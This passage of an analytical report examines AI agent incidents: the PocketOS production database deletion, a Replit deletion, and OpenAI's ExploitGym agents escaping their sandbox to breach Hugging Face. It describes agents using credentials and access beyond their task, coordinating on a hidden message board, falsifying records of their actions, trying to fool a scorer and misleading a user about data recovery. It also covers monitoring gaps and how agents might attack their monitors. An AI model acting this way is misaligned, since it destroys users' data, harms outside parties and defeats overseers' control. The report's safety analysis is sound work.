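Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the PocketOS deletion to April 24, 2026. Crane, the company's founder, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab, an employee of Railway, which hosted the database, later confirmed the main steps in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing. When it found that a credential did not match, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It looked for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent a single command, with the token and the volume's identifier, to Railway's API, which programs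 use to give Railway instructions. Railway immediately deleted the volume, along with the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. Crane says this took nine seconds.

PocketOS restored the most recent usable backup it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by Monday, April 27, when Crane announced the recovery in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

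Crane and Railway describe the backups differently. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the deletion made backups "look unavailable" on the customer's screen. PocketOS therefore restored old data while Railway held a newer copy.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat such details with caution because they came from the chatbot. An explanation that a model writes after the event may not describe what caused its action. The command is better evidence because Railway confirmed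 receiving it.

| | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A role that an AWS engineer was using | A token that Crane had created for domain changes |
| What it allowed | More than AWS expected, including deletion of the environment | Any API action anywhere in the account |
| Rules that were only instructions to the model | None reported | Do not guess, and run no destructive commands unasked |
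| Check that applied to people but not the agent | Normally, a second person's approval | Confirmation and a 48-hour delay on the dashboard |
| Backups | Not discussed; no reported data loss | Customer backups tied to the volume, and Railway's copy at another site |
| Records | An internal review that Amazon has not published | A valid API request and the agent's session in Cursor |

### Inherited permissions

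An agent inherits permissions when it works through a person's account or credential and can therefore do whatever that person can. Coding agents often inherit permissions by default because they run on a programmer's computer under the programmer's login. They can open any file the programmer can, including files that contain tokens. The token in the PocketOS case, like Microsoft's tokens, worked for whoever presented it, so it did not show who had written the request.

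The receiving service's log can therefore record which account a token belongs to, what the request did and when, but not whether a person, a script or an agent composed it. This causes the problem Oswal and Cadeddu describe, in which later logs show only the person. Railway's API treated the PocketOS request the same way it would have treated one from an automated deployment script. Crane knew an agent had sent the request because the agent's session was in Cursor, but Railway had no access to that session when the request arrived.

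The problem also affects prevention, since a service cannot apply stricter rules to agents that it cannot recognize. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) describes a way to separate the two on that company's data platform. An administrator sets a ceiling for agents, and an agent may do only what both the ceiling and the user's own roles allow:

agent's permissions = user's permissions ∩ ceiling

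If a user can read and delete tables but the ceiling permits only reading, the user's agent can only read. The ceiling applies only while an agent is active, so the platform must be able to detect one. An agent that took a person's ordinary token from a file, as the one at PocketOS did, might bypass the ceiling.

Railway's access groups control who can open which projects, and an agent inherits its user's access by design. The same limits apply in the dashboard, the API and Railway's agent tools. This keeps an agent out of projects that its user cannot open, but it would have done little for PocketOS, where the token had access to the whole account.

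### Instructions and enforced permissions

An instruction is text that the model is supposed to follow, while an enforced permission is a check by software outside the model that refuses a forbidden action whatever the model concludes. PocketOS relied on instructions. According to the agent's reply, these included never guessing and never running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the second rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a storage volume. The agent's reply nevertheless treated the deletion as a worse violation of the same principle. An instruction leaves that interpretation to the model when it acts. If the token had been valid only for domain changes, Railway would have refused the deletion however the model understood its rules.

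A similar incident had already occurred in July 2025 on Replit, another coding platform. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent there deleted the database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to production. Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. He said the agent also appeared to mislead him about whether he could recover the data, another reason to distrust agents' explanations of their own mistakes.

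Crane concluded that instructions cannot be the only layer of safety and that enforcement belongs in the token system and the API. Oswal and Cadeddu argue more generally that checks inside an agent's own process are the most common kind and the weakest, because they can fail together with the agent and the same team modifies both. They sell checks that run outside the process, but the PocketOS case supports their argument. The Kiro case shows the limits of such outside checks. AWS's systems presumably enforced the permissions of Kiro's role correctly, but those permissions were too broad.

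Approval prompts in the coding tool fall in between, because they are software but the user chooses when they appear. In *Your AI assistant completely deleted all my files from my computer*, a Cursor forum thread about a different incident, a staff member recommended turning off automatic execution or requiring confirmation for commands such as "rm" and "format." Confirmation for deletion commands would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which used curl, a program for sending web requests. A list of permitted commands that left out curl would have caught it. Crane does not say in the post which settings PocketOS used.

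### What each company controlled at PocketOS

Four companies shared control over the agent, and each could have reduced the risk without the others:

| Company | What it controlled | What it could have done alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model) | How readily the model takes drastic steps without asking | Train the model to stop and ask more reliably |
| Cursor (tool) | Standing instructions, approval prompts and built-in guardrails | Require approval before a command uses a newly found credential |
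| Railway (host) | Token types, the delete command and backups | Delay deletions through the API as it did on the dashboard |
| PocketOS (customer) | Stored tokens, project rules, tool settings and its own backups | Keep the token out of the agent's reach and a recent copy elsewhere |

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root," meaning it gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's token-creation page did not make the choice clear. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes project tokens that work in only one environment, which supports his claim that narrower tokens existed. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume.

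Those limits restrict where a token works, but not what it can do there. Crane wanted to manage domains, and if they belonged to the production environment, a token limited to that environment would presumably have allowed the same deletion. Crane was wrong that Railway had no narrower tokens, but apparently right that none was restricted to one kind of operation.

The four companies also had different information. Railway received a valid command but did not know that the agent was meant to work on staging. The Cursor session contained the task and the command, but the agent had not checked whether the volume was shared with production. PocketOS knew how important the database was, but not what its token allowed. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, who, according to Crane, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had tests for it. Abdelwahab describes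 such tests for Railway's own agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. If the chief executive meant those tests, they covered a route that the Cursor agent did not use.

The missing delay on API deletions was arguably a component fault, because Railway could have found and fixed it alone. Immediate deletion had been a reasonable design for deployment scripts, whose writers decide in advance what to delete, but an agent decides while it runs. Without a delay, nobody had time to intervene, which is a form of the tight coupling seen at Knight Capital. The token was closer to a boundary failure, because Crane assumed that Railway had restricted it to its purpose, while Railway left the customer to choose a suitable type of token.

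### "User error" and "AI error"

Amazon says the Kiro disruption was "user error," not AI error. It told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon is right that a person using that role could have deleted the same environment. But it gave no figures for how often people and agents make such mistakes, so outsiders cannot check that last claim.

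The harm required both the broad permissions and the agent's choice of repair, so each label explains only part of the event. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with a narrower role, and the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. A second engineer might also have rejected the plan if asked to review it.

"User" is also ambiguous. It could mean the engineer who ran Kiro, whoever configured the role, or the managers who decided that an agent should have an engineer's permissions. Docker, which sells software for running agents in isolation, blames the managers' decision, because engineers with those permissions had worked with a colleague who could question their plans. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* also treats missing peer review as the central problem. The lack of review explains more than either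 label, though this explanation depends on the employees' account of the approval rules.

Amazon's response gives that account some support. After the disruption, it made peer review mandatory for production access, which goes beyond correcting one role. According to The Decoder, this is hard to reconcile with a simple user error. But companies often add reviews after ordinary human mistakes too, so the new requirement is weaker evidence than it seems.

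The label "AI error" fits somewhat better at PocketOS. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Crane, however, blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and did not list PocketOS's own decisions among the failures. Others blamed the customer. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply to sungkhum said that people who did not leave production keys in random files "should be fine." Storing the token in such a file was risky, but Crane did not know what the token could do, and Railway has accepted that its design made this easy to miss.

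The labels also suggest different fixes. "User error" suggests training staff and restricting their access, while "AI error" suggests using a better model. Neither directly suggests delaying API deletions, which would have kept PocketOS's data recoverable whichever party was at fault.

### What the companies changed

Amazon added staff training and mandatory peer review. The Stack noted that the company did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's production access. Reviewers can also miss mistakes. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit told Fortune (2026) about AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have brought down the company's database.

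By August 2026, one of the teams that run Kiro was using an agent to investigate production alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) explains that the agent has read-only access to AWS accounts and that an engineer decides how to act on its findings. Reads make up 96.9 percent of its tool calls, so the restriction barely limits its work. The same arrangement would not work for an agent whose job is to change systems, as Kiro's was in December. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) reported in August that AWS had also released Kiro Crew, which lets coding agents continue tasks such as migrations without active supervision. Reduced supervision makes it more important to limit the agents' permissions.

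When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the PocketOS deletion. In a forum thread about another customer's data loss, *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, Cursor's staff said engineers were working on better guardrails for terminal commands.

Railway made the most specific changes. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that volumes deleted through the API would now be recoverable for 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make token choices clearer. It encourages customers to connect agents through a dedicated server that issues short-lived tokens for selected projects, so that no token has to be stored in a file. But when a customer named dimau asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway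 through AI Agents*, an undated thread on Railway's forum, the accepted answer was that Railway had none. The 48-hour delay also does not protect against an agent that overwrites the data inside a volume.

Railway later found that a credential in its own systems allowed too much access. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in October in which an intruder stole a credential meant only for building customers' software. Another internal system accepted the credential as if it belonged to a trusted client and revealed information about other customers' builds. The intruder then obtained some customers' stored settings and secrets, affecting at most 1.85 percent of workspaces, or about 100,000. Unlike the PocketOS accident, this was a deliberate attack that exploited several weaknesses, but in both cases a credential worked well beyond its intended purpose.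 Railway replaced the build credential, restricted which services its build servers could reach, and canceled every user's sessions and tokens.

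## OpenAI agents and the Hugging Face intrusion, 2026: warnings that reached different teams

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not realize its own agents were responsible until July 20. Its staff had more than six weeks to learn of the danger, unlike at PocketOS, where an agent had deleted a database in nine seconds. One team saw agents breaking the rules in late May, on-call staff investigated an alert in June, and security leaders dealt with a compromised server in early July, but nobody put these observations together in time.

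Most of the evidence comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), appeared the same day. So did *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, analyzed the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

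### The test and its sandbox

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find a weakness in software and use it to break in. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model could do if misused and which safeguards it needs before release. Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and collaborate with other agents.

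Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a storage program that it ran on its own servers. Artifactory could reach the internet to download those packages, and every sandbox could reach Artifactory, so it became a possible route to the internet and to other agents.

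### Six weeks of warnings

On May 12, during training and before the ExploitGym runs, an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents all had the same Artifactory credential, which let them write files as well as read them, so they could do this without hacking. By May 26, information on the board had also helped agents find a way to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet.

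Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team it was or whom the team told.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. The next day, a security tool flagged a scan of the internal network. On-call responders correctly traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. But the responders advised that the run did not need to stop, and the agents kept their access for another eight days.

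Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. Staff who investigated the next day found an unauthorized account and unauthorized programs, and opened a security incident. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. They then rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

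According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board at this point, or what the agents' communication meant. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. The gap resembles the structural secrecy in the Challenger case, though OpenAI has not explained how the finding failed to reach those leaders.

Someone who knew only that a server had been hacked could reasonably think it was enough to rebuild it and close the hole. Knowing that supposedly isolated agents had been cooperating for weeks would have given them reason to ask whether the agents would do it again. The research model had trained while the board and the internet access were available, and erasing the board did not remove what the model had learned. On July 8, agents got back onto the internet and built a new board, this time without the shared credential.

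### The intrusion and its discovery

The new runs involved tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues. About 1,200 of them found the new board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal secret information, and about eleven hours later an agent ran its own commands there. By July 13 the agents had run code on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

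KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Hugging Face announced the incident on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Each company held part of the evidence. OpenAI had the agents' records, and Hugging Face found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation, although it is unclear when.

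OpenAI discovered its role only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's accounts. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, and took full control of a machine outside their sandbox.

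On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and this match connected the two incidents. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and announced its involvement on July 21. The attack on OpenAI's systems had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so if the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have remained unaware for much longer.

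| Date | Who received the information | What they knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team | Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet | No reported action |
| June 27 | On-call responders | An ExploitGym run was using the board and probing the network | Advice that the run could continue |
| July 5 | Leaders of the security response | Someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | A rebuilt server and a restart two days later |
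| July 17 | Staff who contacted Hugging Face | Hugging Face had suffered an attack | A customer's inquiry about OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Security responders | ExploitGym agents were misusing Artifactory accounts | An order to stop the runs |

OpenAI has not clarified whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run in June and saw no need, or could only advise. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and approve restarting it, which suggests that staff were unsure before. Responders need tools as well as authority to stop a run quickly, and OpenAI is also building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company.

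### Failures in the four layers

In the identity layer, many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design. This made software easy to install, but it also let one agent leave files where others could find them, and it gave the June intruders a credential to upgrade. Separate credentials would have helped investigators distinguish the agents, but probably would not have isolated them. The second message board appeared after OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads. Wijk and colleagues explain that Artifactory does not seem to have been designed to isolate users, so agents with minimal permissions could still exchange messages.

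OpenAI had deliberately switched off much of the policy layer. Its customers' agents run with instructions to stay within bounds, classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, and an optional second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. In the first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said these safeguards were off because the evaluation was meant to measure the models' full ability. That is a good reason to remove the classifiers, since a model's hacking ability can't be measured if it refuses to hack. The case for removing the reviewer is weaker, because it could in principle allow attacks on the test target and block all others.

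Experiments after the incident support this distinction. In some settings, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the test when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

Without those safeguards, the test relied on the sandbox for containment. OpenAI had balanced the sandbox's security against researchers' needs, based on its "understanding of the threat at the time," which evidently did not include hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries. Switching off the safeguards required a sandbox that could contain an unrestrained model, but the sandbox's designers had planned for something less capable. If different teams made these decisions, this was a seam between the policy layer and the infrastructure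 beneath it.

The orchestration layer gave agents tasks that may have had no solution and a great deal of time to attempt them. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators had suggested that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, and those that did more reasoning were more likely to join the board. An evaluation team would normally treat a list of unsolved tasks as information about a model's limits. A security team could also have used this list to identify agents likely to look for a workaround, but there is no sign that anyone did.

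The logging layer had its largest gap in these evaluations, where the risk was greatest. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted behavior. The monitoring covered most of the company's internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not these evaluations, in which agents had instructions to hack and few safeguards.

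The volume of activity may have made the gap harder to notice. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general cited a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. According to the report, several evaluations ran at once and produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The claims are secondhand, but they are consistent with OpenAI's admission that its monitors did not cover these runs.

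### Whether better monitoring would have been enough

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began early on July 11, so the alert would have come by early July 10, around the time an agent posted the 14 exposed credentials.

The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which makes the estimate plausible. One wrote that the group was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized." Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried hard to falsify the records of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified commands, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs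 that its monitors see. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, the agents' reasoning was more dependable evidence than the record of their actions.

The estimate may still be too favorable. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognize the kinds of behavior involved. If the system it tested included those improvements, the result measures how well it would catch a repeat of this incident, but not how well it would have caught something nobody had seen before.

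An alert also has to lead to a decision. On June 27, the responders investigated an alert and correctly identified the agents' message board, but they had no rule that this finding was serious enough to stop the run. An earlier alert in July might have led to the same response, particularly from people who did not know about the June finding.

### Misaligned models

The most direct explanation is that the models pursued their goal in ways OpenAI did not want. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had at first said they were looking for test solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's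 version made no such check, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, although they recognized that it was out of scope and unethical. A few refused. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behavior. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

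Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits if it means that the model acted far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that it had malicious goals of its own. The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the word, arguing that systems taking ExploitGym are designed to get around restrictions and break into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness."

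Misalignment better explains why the agents attacked than why they were able to continue. OpenAI removed safeguards from these models to see what they could do, so it had to assume that they might misbehave. Staff then saw them do so in May and again in June. A better-behaved model would have prevented the intrusion, but the controls around the agents were there to handle models that misbehave.

### Unknown flaws, commercial pressure and hindsight

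OpenAI's early statements emphasized that the agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. The agents eventually found several such flaws, and no security team can rule out every one. But the first message board did not depend on a flaw. By July 5, OpenAI also knew that someone had used an unknown flaw to take control of Artifactory. It repaired that flaw and put the same program back between the agents and the internet, knowing that there could be another.

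Others point to commercial pressure. In NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos argues that competition gives AI companies little incentive to adopt safety controls that their rivals do without. Restarting the tests two days after finding a compromised server fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with a sincere belief that the repair had worked. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training. It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This shows that OpenAI would accept delays after a public emergency, but not how it would have weighed them in June.

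Axios also noted disclosures by Anthropic and Meta that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Similar incidents at three companies suggest that the causes go beyond the way OpenAI divided its work. Other causes could include competition and the difficulty of containing models that are good at finding flaws.

The best defense of the people who let the run continue is that the danger is easier to see in hindsight. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a network scan can look like a sign that the test is working. In June nobody had seen a group of agents attack another company. The responders may have thought the activity was harmless as long as it stayed inside OpenAI's network.

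That defense is weaker for the May observation. The team had seen agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to, and recognizing this as a containment failure takes no hindsight. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but its shorter account says they "should have." With the stronger wording, OpenAI accepts that it had enough information at the time.

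### How far the organizational explanation can be trusted

Unlike the other accounts, the division of information explains how a company could discover the message board and later restart the tests without its response leaders knowing about it. Each observation also had a less alarming interpretation on its own. Forbidden internet access could be a configuration error, a network scan could be part of a hacking test, and rebuilding a compromised server could fix it. Someone with all three reports would have found those interpretations harder to accept.

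But this explanation rests mainly on OpenAI's word. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 agent transcripts with unedited reasoning, so they are a strong source on what the agents did. They did not examine OpenAI's investigation, its plans to prevent another incident, or the earlier episodes in training. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and did not try to confirm its claims. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their findings, but they stated that they had disclosed any other redactions important to their conclusions. Their findings therefore cannot establish who told whom about the message board, or why the on-call staff let the run continue.

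OpenAI also has an interest in how people understand the incident, because poor coordination is less damaging than a deliberate decision to ignore a danger. But the company volunteered the warnings of May and June, which make it look worse than an account limited to unknown flaws would have. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI also did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, which could show whether it had told them to leave other companies' systems alone.

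### The 30-minute rule and other reforms

OpenAI promised changes to its plan for handling AI safety incidents. Four of them address the problems of the preceding weeks:

- **Escalation triggers.** A list of behaviors will determine when staff must pass a concern on and how they must respond. It will include attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorized coordination between agents.
- **Named teams.** The plan will specify which security, safety and other teams must take part in a response.
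- **Decision rights.** It will clarify who decides to pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart.
- **A time limit.** For the most severe alerts, the teams that receive a page are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

The time limit reverses the burden of proof. In June, the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was mistaken, and they could not have, because the scan was real and the agents were using a message board. This assumes that OpenAI would have classed the alert as severe, which depends on a list of triggers that the company was still developing in August. The attention to restarts also matters because the decision to resume testing on July 7 gave the agents their second chance.

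The rule would have been fast enough for this incident. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so a pause should come within about an hour. About eleven hours passed between the first leak of secrets from Hugging Face and the first commands an agent ran there. The rule would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in seconds. OpenAI is working on infrastructure to end evaluations automatically if staff do not answer a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

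OpenAI has also extended chain-of-thought monitoring to all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra-class models, it requires monitoring for every use that involves tools. OpenAI has tightened sandboxes and restricted internet access, and it is training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. If that training works, it will remove one of the agents' main reasons for searching beyond their task.

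Stopping everything connected with the incident took much longer than 30 minutes. OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym by July 20, but it reported that the last known workloads of the research model's family were not shut down until July 23. On July 29 it found and stopped another copy that was still receiving a little traffic. To halt a model, a company needs to know everywhere the model is running.

### Safety staff, threats to monitoring and a lawsuit

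OpenAI reorganized its safety staff during the same summer. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on July 11, the day the agents breached Hugging Face, that head of safety Johannes Heidecke was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. In August, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarized the report and added OpenAI's denial a day later. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

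Both sides agree that responsibility is divided by subject, but they disagree about whether a team still unites the parts. The reported change came too late to explain the warnings missed in May and June, but it matters for the next incident. OpenAI notes in its report that agents' behavior does not always fit neatly into existing safety or security categories. The message board was both a security problem and an alignment problem. Because each subject has its own leader, the connection between them has to come from the head of safety or the new response plan.

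Agents could also attack the new monitoring. The agents that attacked OpenAI's systems in July obtained credentials for the security tool's sensors, and OpenAI now advises organizations to assume that models may attack the controls around them. The 30-minute rule takes effect only after an alert, so an agent that can weaken the monitor can keep the rule from applying.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. It also alleges that the company broke its own policies and "ignored or missed signs" that agents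 had escaped. Those are different failures, and the public evidence does not yet show which occurred in June.

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. These are one side's claims, and no court has ruled on them. The case could produce evidence that the outside researchers did not seek, including internal messages about the May observation and the June decision to let the run continue.

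## What the cases share, where they differ, and what larger samples show

The table compares the six cases, treating Kiro and PocketOS as one. Where two explanations cover different parts of a case, it lists both.

| Case | Owners of the main controls | First warning | Time until someone acted on it | Who could stop the activity | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Thiokol and several levels of NASA | A 1977 joint test; an objection to this launch the evening before | Nobody stopped the launch | NASA's senior launch officials, who never heard the objection | Structural secrecy |
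| Black Hawks, 1994 | The Air Force and the Army | Helicopter pilots' complaints about fighters, six months before | No remedy before the shootdown | The command officer on the AWACS, and the fighter pilots | Boundary failure |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One company | Emails from 8:01 a.m. | Over two hours, including about 45 minutes of trading | Unclear, since Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the router | Component fault at the start; tight coupling for the size of the loss |
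| Microsoft email, 2023 | Microsoft's identity and mail teams | The State Department's alert, after the theft had begun | About 17 days to revoke the key | Microsoft alone | Boundary failure for the mail flaw; underinvestment for the old key |
| Coding agents, 2025–26 | AWS (Kiro); Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS | None reported | No time at PocketOS; unknown for Kiro | Railway and PocketOS, too late to use it; unclear for Kiro | Boundary failure over the PocketOS token, then tight coupling |
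| OpenAI agents, 2026 | OpenAI's research and security staff | Rule-breaking that a team saw around May 26 | About 54 days to order the runs stopped | Unclear in June | Structural secrecy |

No explanation fits all six cases. Structural secrecy fits best at NASA and OpenAI, where people had noticed a specific danger and had hours or weeks to pass the information on. Boundary failure fits best where two owners each relied on the other for the same check.

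Tight coupling explains how much damage the failures did better than it explains why they happened. Speed made Knight's mistake extremely expensive, but it did not cause the firm's risk limits to be unable to block orders. At PocketOS, the token allowed the deletion long before the agent found the token. Amazon has published too little about Kiro to classify that disruption with confidence.

Extra time was of limited help because the people with the evidence often could not stop the activity or did not know whether they could. The email theft is the clearest example, since the State Department saw the intrusion but only Microsoft could revoke the key. The Black Hawk case is an exception. The command officer could hear the pilots and had the authority to stop the attack, but he did not see that a decision was due because he did not realize how soon they would fire.

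In five of the six cases, one part of the arrangement had changed while another part that depended on it stayed the same:

- The Black Hawk task force lost the person who handled communication between the Army and the Air Force.
- Knight reused a flag that could still activate old code.
- Microsoft's mail system began to use a shared list of keys while old consumer keys were still valid.
- Railway had designed immediate deletion for scripts, and then customers began using agents.
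- OpenAI's sandbox was no match for agents that pooled their discoveries.

Challenger is the exception, because the joint was weak from the start.

### When a component fault explains much of the harm

In several cases, one owner acting alone could have prevented much of the harm. A sound joint would have saved Challenger regardless of what its managers told each other. One more check at Knight or Microsoft, or a delay on deletions at Railway, would also have helped. The Black Hawk shootdown fits this pattern least, because no single repair would have closed all the gaps.

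The trouble often began with a component fault, and other controls failed to contain it because of organizational seams. Copying the new code to Knight's eighth server would have prevented the loss on August 1, but the limits would still have been disconnected and would not have stopped the next faulty order program.

This reasoning can go too far, because an analyst can nearly always find another control that might have helped and call the missing connection a seam. The label is justified only if there is evidence that the owners' assumptions, information or authority did not match. In the Microsoft case, the mail developers' mistaken belief about the library is such evidence. The evidence is weaker in the Knight case because it is unclear who owned each control.

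### Cases chosen because they failed

All six cases ended in harm, so they cannot show how often seams cause harm. Suppose nine in ten companies divide control of their agents among several teams. Even if this division made no difference to safety, about nine in ten failures would occur at companies with divided control. To find out whether seams raise the risk, a researcher would also need to know how often divided controls work and how often controls with a single owner fail.

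Boundaries that work seldom lead to an investigation, so the cases overrepresent failures. They do include some that worked, such as the F-16 squadron that obtained the helicopters' schedule and the State Department's prompt call to Microsoft. Nobody knows how many similar efforts prevented other accidents. Research on high reliability organizations has the opposite bias because it began with organizations that had good safety records.

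Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy from her study of Challenger, and Snook developed practical drift from his study of the Black Hawk shootdown, so we should expect each explanation to fit its own case. The later cases are better tests, though they share the problem of being selected by outcome.

### Engine parts whose designers did not talk

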